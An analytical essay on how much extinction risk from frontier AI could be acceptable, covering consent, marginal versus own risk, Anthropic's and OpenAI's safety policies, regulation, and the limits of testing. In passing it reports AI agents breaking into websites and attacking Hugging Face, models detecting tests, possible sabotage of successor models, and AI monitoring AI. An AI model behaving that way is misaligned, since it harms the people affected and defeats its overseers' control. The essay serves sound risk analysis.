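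People also have different amounts to gain from AI. Suppose it could give everyone 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to hurry.

In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 percent. This gives the objection some moral force, since comfortable people in rich countries may be too ready to turn down a gamble that the poor would take. But the comparison assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the money went to shareholders in California, a farmer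 in Malawi would bear the same risk for a much smaller gain.

Residents who lose their homes in a nuclear accident can claim compensation and start again elsewhere, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A developer could in theory pay people in advance, as employers pay extra for dangerous work. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 10 percent risk of extinction would cost $1 million per American, or $340 trillion in all, which is more than ten times the country's GDP. Even that is probably too little, because people usually want much more than a thousand times as much money to accept a risk a thousand times larger.

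No payment could restore the future that extinction would destroy. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Bostrom likewise notes that x in his formula could be the share of people who die. The formula would then favour killing 97 percent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life each. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, or base any policy on the formula alone, but the result is a good reason not to judge by average life expectancy alone. Extinction would be even worse, because nobody would survive to rebuild.

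A limit for one launch also becomes much looser if companies can use it repeatedly. Scott Aaronson's 2 percent limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", is meant to cover AI development as a whole. If companies applied it separately to every new model, it would allow a total extinction risk of just over 50 percent after 35 releases. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum post about repeated gambles, replies that a success might make the world safe enough that no more gambles are needed. But only the last launch could have that effect, so the risks of all the earlier ones would still add up.

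### Voluntary and imposed risk

In February 2026, Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove reports. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17 percent, which is within Amodei's range. Bostrom rejects the comparison because roulette cures nothing. That objection is fair, but surgery is a poor comparison too, because a heart patient consents to the operation, while AI companies would be putting eight billion people at risk whether or not they had agreed to it.

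Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent matters in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on them or earned from them. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as living near a power plant.

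Starr also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with ten times the benefit could be a thousand times as dangerous. Hubinger's average yearly risk is about 105 times Britain's upper limit for the public, and by Starr's rule less than five times the benefit would justify it. But Starr based his rule on a handful of ordinary activities, none of which could kill everyone. He also suggested that people use the death rate from disease, about one in 100 a year, as a yardstick for the risks they choose. Hubinger's average is already at that level, and nobody except the developers has chosen to take that risk.

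In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's method, which assumed that if society lives with a risk, people must find it acceptable. They instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their spouses, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of these were too dangerous as they stood. They would accept more risk when the benefits were greater or the activity was voluntary, but they also cared whether a danger was familiar, well understood and under their control.

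Slovic and his colleagues later suggested that much of people's apparent dislike of imposed risks is a dislike of things that tend to come with them, such as unfairness and the potential for disaster. If so, Starr's factor of a thousand is not a reliable measure of how much consent raises the risk people will accept. But this does little to support a looser limit for AI, because the danger from advanced AI is unfamiliar, poorly understood and beyond most people's control, and it could kill everyone at once.

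Häggström accepts that society can't ask each person for consent the way a hospital does. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build a railway, but anyone without a veto would not have consented. He therefore asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk and have a real chance to vote on it. In his reply to Bostrom, he goes further and asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

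No reactor has ever had that much support, but no reactor could kill people in every country. A vote would still be an imperfect substitute for a patient's consent, because the losing side would face the same danger and young children would have no say. Societies usually let a public authority set the limit and take responsibility for it. A government could openly decide that AI's benefits justify more risk than a chemical plant's, but a company that makes this decision for itself has an obvious conflict of interest.

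### What the public would accept

Surveys show that many people worry about AI, but they reveal little about how much risk people would accept. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters. Warnings about AI have been publicized far more since then, so the figure may well be higher now.

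A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, came closer to measuring consent. About 64 percent of the American adults surveyed said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Häggström also thinks the polls show a silent majority for slowing down. But respondents could have understood "proved safe" to mean anything from a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-a-hundred risk.

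None of these surveys asked what probability of extinction people would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Häggström guesses that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would take for the chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, although a cancer patient might answer differently. A useful survey would have to describe the benefits, offer the option of waiting, and state the risk both as a percentage and as odds, in case the format affects people's answers.

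## How much of the risk belongs to one developer

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is for AI as a whole, including systems from Anthropic, its competitors and future companies. A risk limit for a reactor or chemical plant covers only that facility, and aviation regulators go further by giving each possible failure a small share of the total. Assigning Hubinger's full estimate to each developer would hold it responsible for risk from other companies' systems.

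Even if five developers shared a 10 percent risk equally, each would account for two percentage points over ten years, or about 0.2 percent a year, which is 20 times Britain's upper limit for members of the public. A developer would have to account for less than a hundredth of the total risk to fall below that limit, and less than a ten-thousandth to fall below the Dutch limit for chemical plants.

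### Total, own and marginal risk

Total risk is the chance that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe. A developer's own risk is the chance that its systems cause one. Its marginal risk is the total risk with the developer minus the total risk if it left.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk managers have to consider foreseeable misuse, so a developer's own risk should include a terrorist using its model to design a virus, as well as accidents in its own data centres. It leaves out the company's effect on its competitors. If the company's success makes them hurry and one of them then loses control of its AI, that catastrophe is part of the competitor's own risk, but it also counts towards the first company's marginal risk. Marginal risk also takes account of the company's good effects, such as safety research that competitors copy.

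The risk from a developer's own systems can differ from its marginal risk, which is the total risk with the developer minus the total risk without it. As an invented example, suppose the total risk of extinction over the next ten years is 10 percent, with one percentage point coming from a careful developer's systems and nine from its competitors' systems. If the careful developer closed, its one point would disappear, but its customers and staff would move to less careful companies, which would also have less safety research to copy. If this raised the competitors' risk from 9 to 10.5 percent, the careful developer's marginal risk would be minus half a percentage point.

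The developer's own risk is about 0.1 percent a year, 1,000 times the Dutch limit, so it fails an absolute standard. Yet closing the developer would make everybody less safe. Half a percentage point of risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths, so a regulator couldn't dismiss this argument as a technicality.

But the result depends entirely on how competitors would respond.

| What competitors do if the careful developer leaves | Total risk without it | Its own risk if it stays | Its marginal risk |
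|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, with less safety research to copy | 10.5% | 1% | −0.5 points |
| Take over its work just as safely | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Carry on as before | 9% | 1% | +1 point |
| Slow down, with one fewer company to beat | 7% | 1% | +3 points |

Staying reduces the total risk only if leaving would raise the competitors' risk by more than the developer's own share. Suppose the developer's directors can't tell whether the first row or the last is true. Staying lowers the total by half a point if the first row is true and raises it by three points if the last row is, so they would have to be about 86 percent sure of the first row for staying to be the safer choice.

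### How Anthropic puts the defence

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

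The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

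In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

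Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to the company.

These clauses may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for automated research in a filing on 10 November 2026 for its planned share sale. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. It does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, has reached the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. If Anthropic is close to building a highly capable model, whether its promise to delay applies depends largely on what OpenAI, Google and others are about to build, which Anthropic can't easily find out.

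OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted competitor clauses of their own in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, which requires little if the competitor has hardly any. Under Google DeepMind's less specific Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's use of its own safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

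### A promise that depended on other companies

Anthropic's change of policy angered many people who had taken the earlier promise at face value. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The person who led the policy's rewrite replies in *responsible scaling policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The same post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if others didn't, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

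Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse, but they would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it won't keep. That seems right, because a promise that a company would abandon as soon as a competitor caught up offers little protection, and governments are better off knowing this before they decide whether to rely on voluntary commitments.

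The new policy also makes the defence easier to examine. Anthropic must say so when it thinks one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal risk is small. If it relies on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how Anthropic is run.

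### When every developer makes the same plea

If five identical developers together created a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each would be responsible for two percentage points. But if one closed, the other four would take over its work and the total would stay at 10 percent, so each developer's marginal risk would be zero. Each could truthfully say that closing on its own would change nothing, even though the risk would vanish if all five stopped.

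The main weakness of the argument that "others would build it anyway" is that it gives a government no reason not to stop all the companies, even if it can be a good reason for one company not to stop alone. Anthropic defines its version of the argument as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable only if nothing will change what the other companies do, and a law or an agreement between the companies might change that.

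A developer can make a stronger claim if it is more careful than whoever would replace it. The least careful company can't honestly say this, so the defence does not excuse every company equally. But each company tends to believe it is the careful one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, reports that each American company thinks it must win because only it will use the technology morally, which can be true of at most one of them.

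The companies also know little about one another's safeguards. If two developers each wrongly think the other is less careful, both may relax their precautions and feel justified.

### The developer as its own judge

Amodei says that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

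This is a plausible way for a careful company to reduce its competitors' risk, but Amodei doesn't estimate the size of the reduction. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for staying at the frontier, because a company slightly behind might keep much of its good influence while putting less pressure on its competitors.

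Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, doubts that Anthropic's overall effect is good. Zarkesh joined the company in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable AI at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh believes this put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same and helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation).

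In terms of the invented example, Zarkesh thinks the true answer may be nearer the last row of the table than the first. The letter also gives a reason why people inside Anthropic might not notice this. The company's main excuse for going fast is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so the better it thinks of its competitors, the harder its own speed is to justify. Employees who see their work as altruistic also have a personal reason to think badly of OpenAI.

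Zarkesh cites OpenAI's recent decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which show how fast its underlying models are improving. Companies normally keep this information secret, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would release theirs. Zarkesh sees the decision as a sign of good faith that could help the companies agree on a slower pace, but acknowledges that OpenAI may also favour a system based on this measure because it would benefit from one.

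Anthropic's motive for bias is a good reason to want somebody else to do the calculation, even though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about its competitors. Approval by the board and the trust is better than approval by the chief executive alone, but the board and the trust are both part of the company's own governance. Anthropic also grades the danger from its present models in words instead of numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Outsiders can't compare either phrase with a limit, or use it to work out how much total risk would change if Anthropic left.

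Marginal risk is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had closed. Competitors' responses when it slows down offer partial evidence. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Zarkesh credits the company with other sacrifices it made alone, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. If competitors also slow down, that would count against the claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing, but Anthropic's defence will look stronger if they rush to take its customers.

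### Leaving, and stopping at a fixed limit

Jacob Coxon had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them. In his resignation post, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He judged them by an absolute standard and did not say which was better.

Bengio applied a similar standard a month later, on 8 October 2026, in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He rejects the arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that one American company must reach it before another. He believes that none of the companies and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, it matters less who wins, because replacing a careless developer with a careful one only helps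 if the careful one's precautions work.

Bengio also writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this is stricter than any limit for reactors or aircraft, and no technology could meet it. Amodei makes the usual reply that nobody can reduce a risk to zero. That is correct, but a developer can't use it to defend a risk far above every limit that regulators use.

A fixed limit would avoid the problem with zero. Under one possible rule, a developer would have to stop if independent assessors put the chance that its next model causes extinction above one in a million, even if its competitors were worse. Suppose the industry releases 100 frontier models over ten years and the total risk of extinction from them is 10 percent. The average risk per model is then about one in 950. Anyone who accepts that total but thinks each of their own company's models is below one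 in a million has to attribute almost all of the danger to other companies.

If every developer obeyed the rule and the assessors were right, 100 releases would carry a total risk of at most about one in 10,000. If only the careful developer from the invented example obeyed it, that developer would have to stop, and the total risk would rise by half a point to 10.5 percent. The rule therefore works much better as a law than as a private vow. The example doesn't rule out defending the vow on the grounds that a company shouldn't take part in endangering everyone, even to prevent something worse, or that its refusal would persuade others.

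Bengio's own proposal has a similar difficulty, because the companies could become more dangerous if the people who care most about safety leave. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, particularly their access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the aim of getting the next model ready to sell. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers.

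*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who face this dilemma. They may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may take their place if they and their companies stop. Benton left for METR, which assesses AI companies' systems from outside. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present rate could be a win, though like Amodei he believes companies would need the government's help to agree on this legally.

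### "Better than its rivals" and "acceptably safe"

Both descriptions can be true of the same developer, but neither implies the other. The careful developer in the example may pose less risk than all its competitors and still exceed a limit by a factor of 1,000. If every developer were below the limit, even the worst of them would be acceptably safe by that standard.

Even a developer's claim to be better than its competitors needs evidence. Benton notes that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but he attributes this partly to luck. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents, and he doesn't want other companies to treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone.

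A regulator who could close only the careful developer would have a reason to leave it open, because closing it would raise the total risk. But most governments that could close one developer could regulate all those in their territory. Suppose domestic companies account for eight of the ten points, and stopping them all would double the foreign companies' risk from two points to four. The total would still fall from 10 percent to 4. The regulator could also require every developer to take the careful one's precautions, which would cut the risk without closing anyone. Anthropic supports something like this, writing in its own policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

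The company's marginal risk is only one of the things an employee should weigh when deciding whether to stay. A safety researcher may reasonably stay at a company whose risk is far above any limit if the work makes its models safer and the likely replacement would do it worse. Somebody who makes the models more capable has a weaker reason to stay, because that work also pushes competitors to go faster. Both should compare staying with taking the best job available elsewhere, not with doing nothing.

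A customer who is going to buy AI anyway has a reason to choose the more careful developer. But that developer's product may still not be acceptably safe, and buying it may still do harm, because the money also pays for the next model.

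## What companies and regulators require, and whether low risk could be shown

AI companies follow rules called capability thresholds. When a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help a science student make a biological weapon, the company adds safeguards. It doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, just as a landlord can follow a rule that any staircase with more than ten steps must have a handrail without knowing how often people fall.

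But the tenants can't learn whether the stairs are safe enough once the handrail is up just by counting steps. Somebody also has to decide how many falls are too many, and then check whether the stairs meet that standard.

### Why companies measure abilities instead of risk

A company can test a model's abilities itself, for example by asking it questions that normally take a trained virologist to answer. To estimate the risk, the company must also know how many people want to make a dangerous virus, how skilled they are and how well society could respond. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about terrorists. There are also few past incidents to learn from.

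A model that only fifty vetted scientists can use is less dangerous than an equally capable one that anybody can download. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, not how likely the disaster was. They warn that this can make a threshold needlessly strict. It could also make a threshold too loose, and nobody can tell which without an estimate of the risk.

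A risk limit addresses harm directly. It also lets a company compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance prevents the company from seeing an alarming estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues' main argument against limits is that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable. Limits also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as how much a model helps terrorists to obtain a virus and how much it helps them to grow it. Someone also has to decide how much a life or a future generation is worth, which companies already do implicitly whenever they release a model.

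Their advice is to use a risk limit to help choose the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an engineered epidemic. Ten groups a year try to get the model's help, and its safeguards fail to stop one attempt in 100. For a group that gets through, the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The added risk is

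10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 per year, which is ten times the limit. The company could make its safeguards ten times more reliable. Or it could set its threshold at the point where a model raises a group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, and release nothing more capable until the safeguards improve.

The numbers are invented, and in practice experts would have to guess most of them. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the same threshold would allow ten times the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions about AI but not to settle them until the estimates improve.

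SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety policies, wants companies to make firmer commitments. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should first state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and then work out which safeguards each level of ability requires. In the epidemic example, this tolerance and the model's ability together determine how reliable the safeguards must be.

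Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that gives a probability and a severity per unit of time. They would accept a probability for a described scenario until companies can manage that. Their illustration, at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, shows that stating a number doesn't make a company cautious.

They think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft. In the meantime, companies should set their own and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A developer that accepted a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death for members of the public would have to explain why AI should be allowed ten times Britain's upper limit.

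A company with no stated risk tolerance can let the risk grow without deciding to. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which developers compare each new model only with their previous one or with competitors' models. If a developer accepts a 10 percent increase in risk with each new model, the risk can more than double after eight models, though each increase looks small.

### How twelve companies scored

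*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. Each company received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, based on how fully and firmly its policy addressed it. Writing "we may consider" pausing development earned a lower score than writing "we will".

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores are for written commitments and don't measure how safe the companies' models are.

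Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22 percent, because it described the catastrophes it wants to prevent. xAI went further in one respect by quantifying the harm as more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company said what probability of such harm it would accept, and without one, these definitions give little guidance on how safe a system has to be.

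Most of the leaders' talk of extinction is about misalignment. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for this danger because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

SaferAI graded companies against a standard it had written itself, which partly explains the low scores. It had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A policy can also score well even if the company ignores it. xAI had promised to share its test results, yet it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. These problems don't affect the finding that no company stated an acceptable probability, which anyone can check in the twelve policies.

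### "Low", "strong" and "sufficiently minimized"

Stelling and colleagues graded an older version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company still promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic instead says that developers should make a "strong argument" that certain things will not happen, including sabotage by AI systems that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

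That sentence isn't of much use without a number. If the odds of extinction were 10 percent and sabotage raised them to 10.1 percent, some people might not call the change substantial, even though it would amount to eight million expected deaths.

Anthropic defines abilities more precisely than risk. It will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation were plausibly a substantial cause. Since it can define an ability this carefully, it could presumably be more specific about risk than "strong".

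Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. In a 2025 pilot report, it called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" and did not claim to have reached a risk level set in advance. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because its models had become too good for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

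Risk ratings expressed in words, such as "low", can't be added together as numbers can. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 expected casualties per million launches. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three together, which was easy because the old limits were numbers. Anthropic has promised an overall assessment as well as one for each AI danger, but readers can't check how the ratings combine.

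The August report does outline a calculation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the danger into known misalignment, undetected misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and undetected misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It treats the risk from each as the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then describes these quantities in words rather than numbers. It argues that the total risk is very low but rates it "low" to allow for errors in the argument. This adjustment is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether it raises the estimated risk by a factor of two or a thousand.

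The report also shows how an estimate can go wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. In the epidemic example, safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100 would have stopped none of those made through these chats. Mowshowitz also notes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. It deserves credit for disclosing these failures, but they are a reason to doubt any argument that assumes its safeguards are working.

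In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed this section and then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic was planning. In the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The risk may still have been very low.

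Hubinger's estimate is mostly about future systems, while the August report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The estimate therefore doesn't contradict a rating of "low". The subjects overlap, though, because Anthropic also considers whether today's models could sabotage their successors. If Hubinger is right, some developer will eventually build a model that deserves a much worse rating, and the outcome will then depend on whether that developer notices in time and stops.

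OpenAI's wording is no more exact. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promised not to release highly capable models until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's leaders decide whether it has done so, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

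In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is an improvement because someone has to make the argument before the model is used more widely, but "safe enough" still has to be defined.

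Altman has given no probability to compare with these policies. Christiano's personal estimate of the chance of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and it covers the whole industry. But models that could take over that soon may already be in training, so OpenAI can't dismiss his estimate as being about the distant future.

### What governments ask for

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most chose abilities, and governments have largely done the same.

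The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and must not proceed if the risk fails them. For the main dangers, which include biological weapons and loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Adding estimates of risk is optional. The company chooses its own limit, but must leave a safety margin and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

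California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of such an incident but sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. Large developers must publish a safety policy and face penalties of up to $1 million each time they break it, which gives them a reason to promise little. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its duties in California and the EU.

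| Document | Harm | How much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems | "substantially higher odds" of catastrophe (for sabotage by AI) |
| OpenAI's policy, April 2025 | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | any risk not "sufficiently minimized" |
| EU code of practice | weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | the company decides and explains why |
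| California's SB 53 | over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | a "foreseeable and material" risk |

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments announced so far cover who checks the companies and how, but not the probability of a disaster. Since nobody has set a limit for that risk, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy but can't determine whether the risk is low enough.

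The January standards could include a numerical risk limit, though the companies seem unlikely to ask for one. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" safety rules.

### Why testing can't prove that a disaster is very rare

If a government set a limit as strict as the one for aircraft, a company would have to show that its system met it. The obvious way is to run the system for a long time and see whether anything goes wrong.

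If a system fails at an average rate of λ times per hour, its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). This chance is about 5 percent when λn equals 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below

λ = 3 / n

Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 34 years. If one copy failed during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

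Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem and possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One shortcut is to record how much rarer failures become as programmers fix bugs, and then extrapolate. They found that this still takes far too much testing to establish such a low failure rate.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and check the versions against one another. This relies on the versions failing independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and in experiments the versions failed together more often than they would by chance. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

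AI companies have far more users than an aircraft has test pilots, but even a year of heavy use without a catastrophe would not show that the risk is low. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and a year passes without a catastrophe. The company can then be 95 percent confident that catastrophes happen, on average, fewer than three times per 365 billion conversations, which is three times a year at the same level of use. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million years.

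Nobody seriously expects today's chatbots to cause three catastrophes a year. People have other reasons to think the danger is lower, such as the models' limited abilities. A company has to rely on those reasons because its safety record alone provides almost no evidence about the risk of such rare events.

Even 30,000 years without a failure would prove little about a different model, and companies replace their models every few months. A model may also behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested. And the calculation assumes that engineers can observe a failure and continue their work, which they could not do after human extinction.

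### How aviation manages without the test

Aircraft makers can't test for 340,000 years either. They know from physics how metal cracks and how often pumps wear out, and can test each part separately. They install backups that work in different ways and in different places, so one fire or leak is unlikely to disable them all. A new airliner also resembles earlier ones that have flown many millions of hours.

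Regulators have largely accepted Butler and Finelli's point about software, and don't ask manufacturers to prove a failure rate for the code. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, the amount of checking depends on how bad a failure would be. When a failure could be catastrophic, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test every decision the program can make. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore doesn't mean anyone has measured the chance of a fatal bug.

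This somewhat weakens the comparison with AI, since even aviation can't put a reliable number on every risk. But AI developers lack most of what aviation uses instead. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code written line by line, and no theory predicts what a model will do in a new situation as reliably as physics predicts the load on a wing. Developers do have backups, such as using one AI to monitor another, but two AIs trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

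AI also has a short service history, and that history is least useful for judging risk where the danger is greatest. Companies build a new AI model because it may be able to do things that no earlier model could, whereas a new airliner usually does much the same job as the last one.

### What a safety case can and can't do

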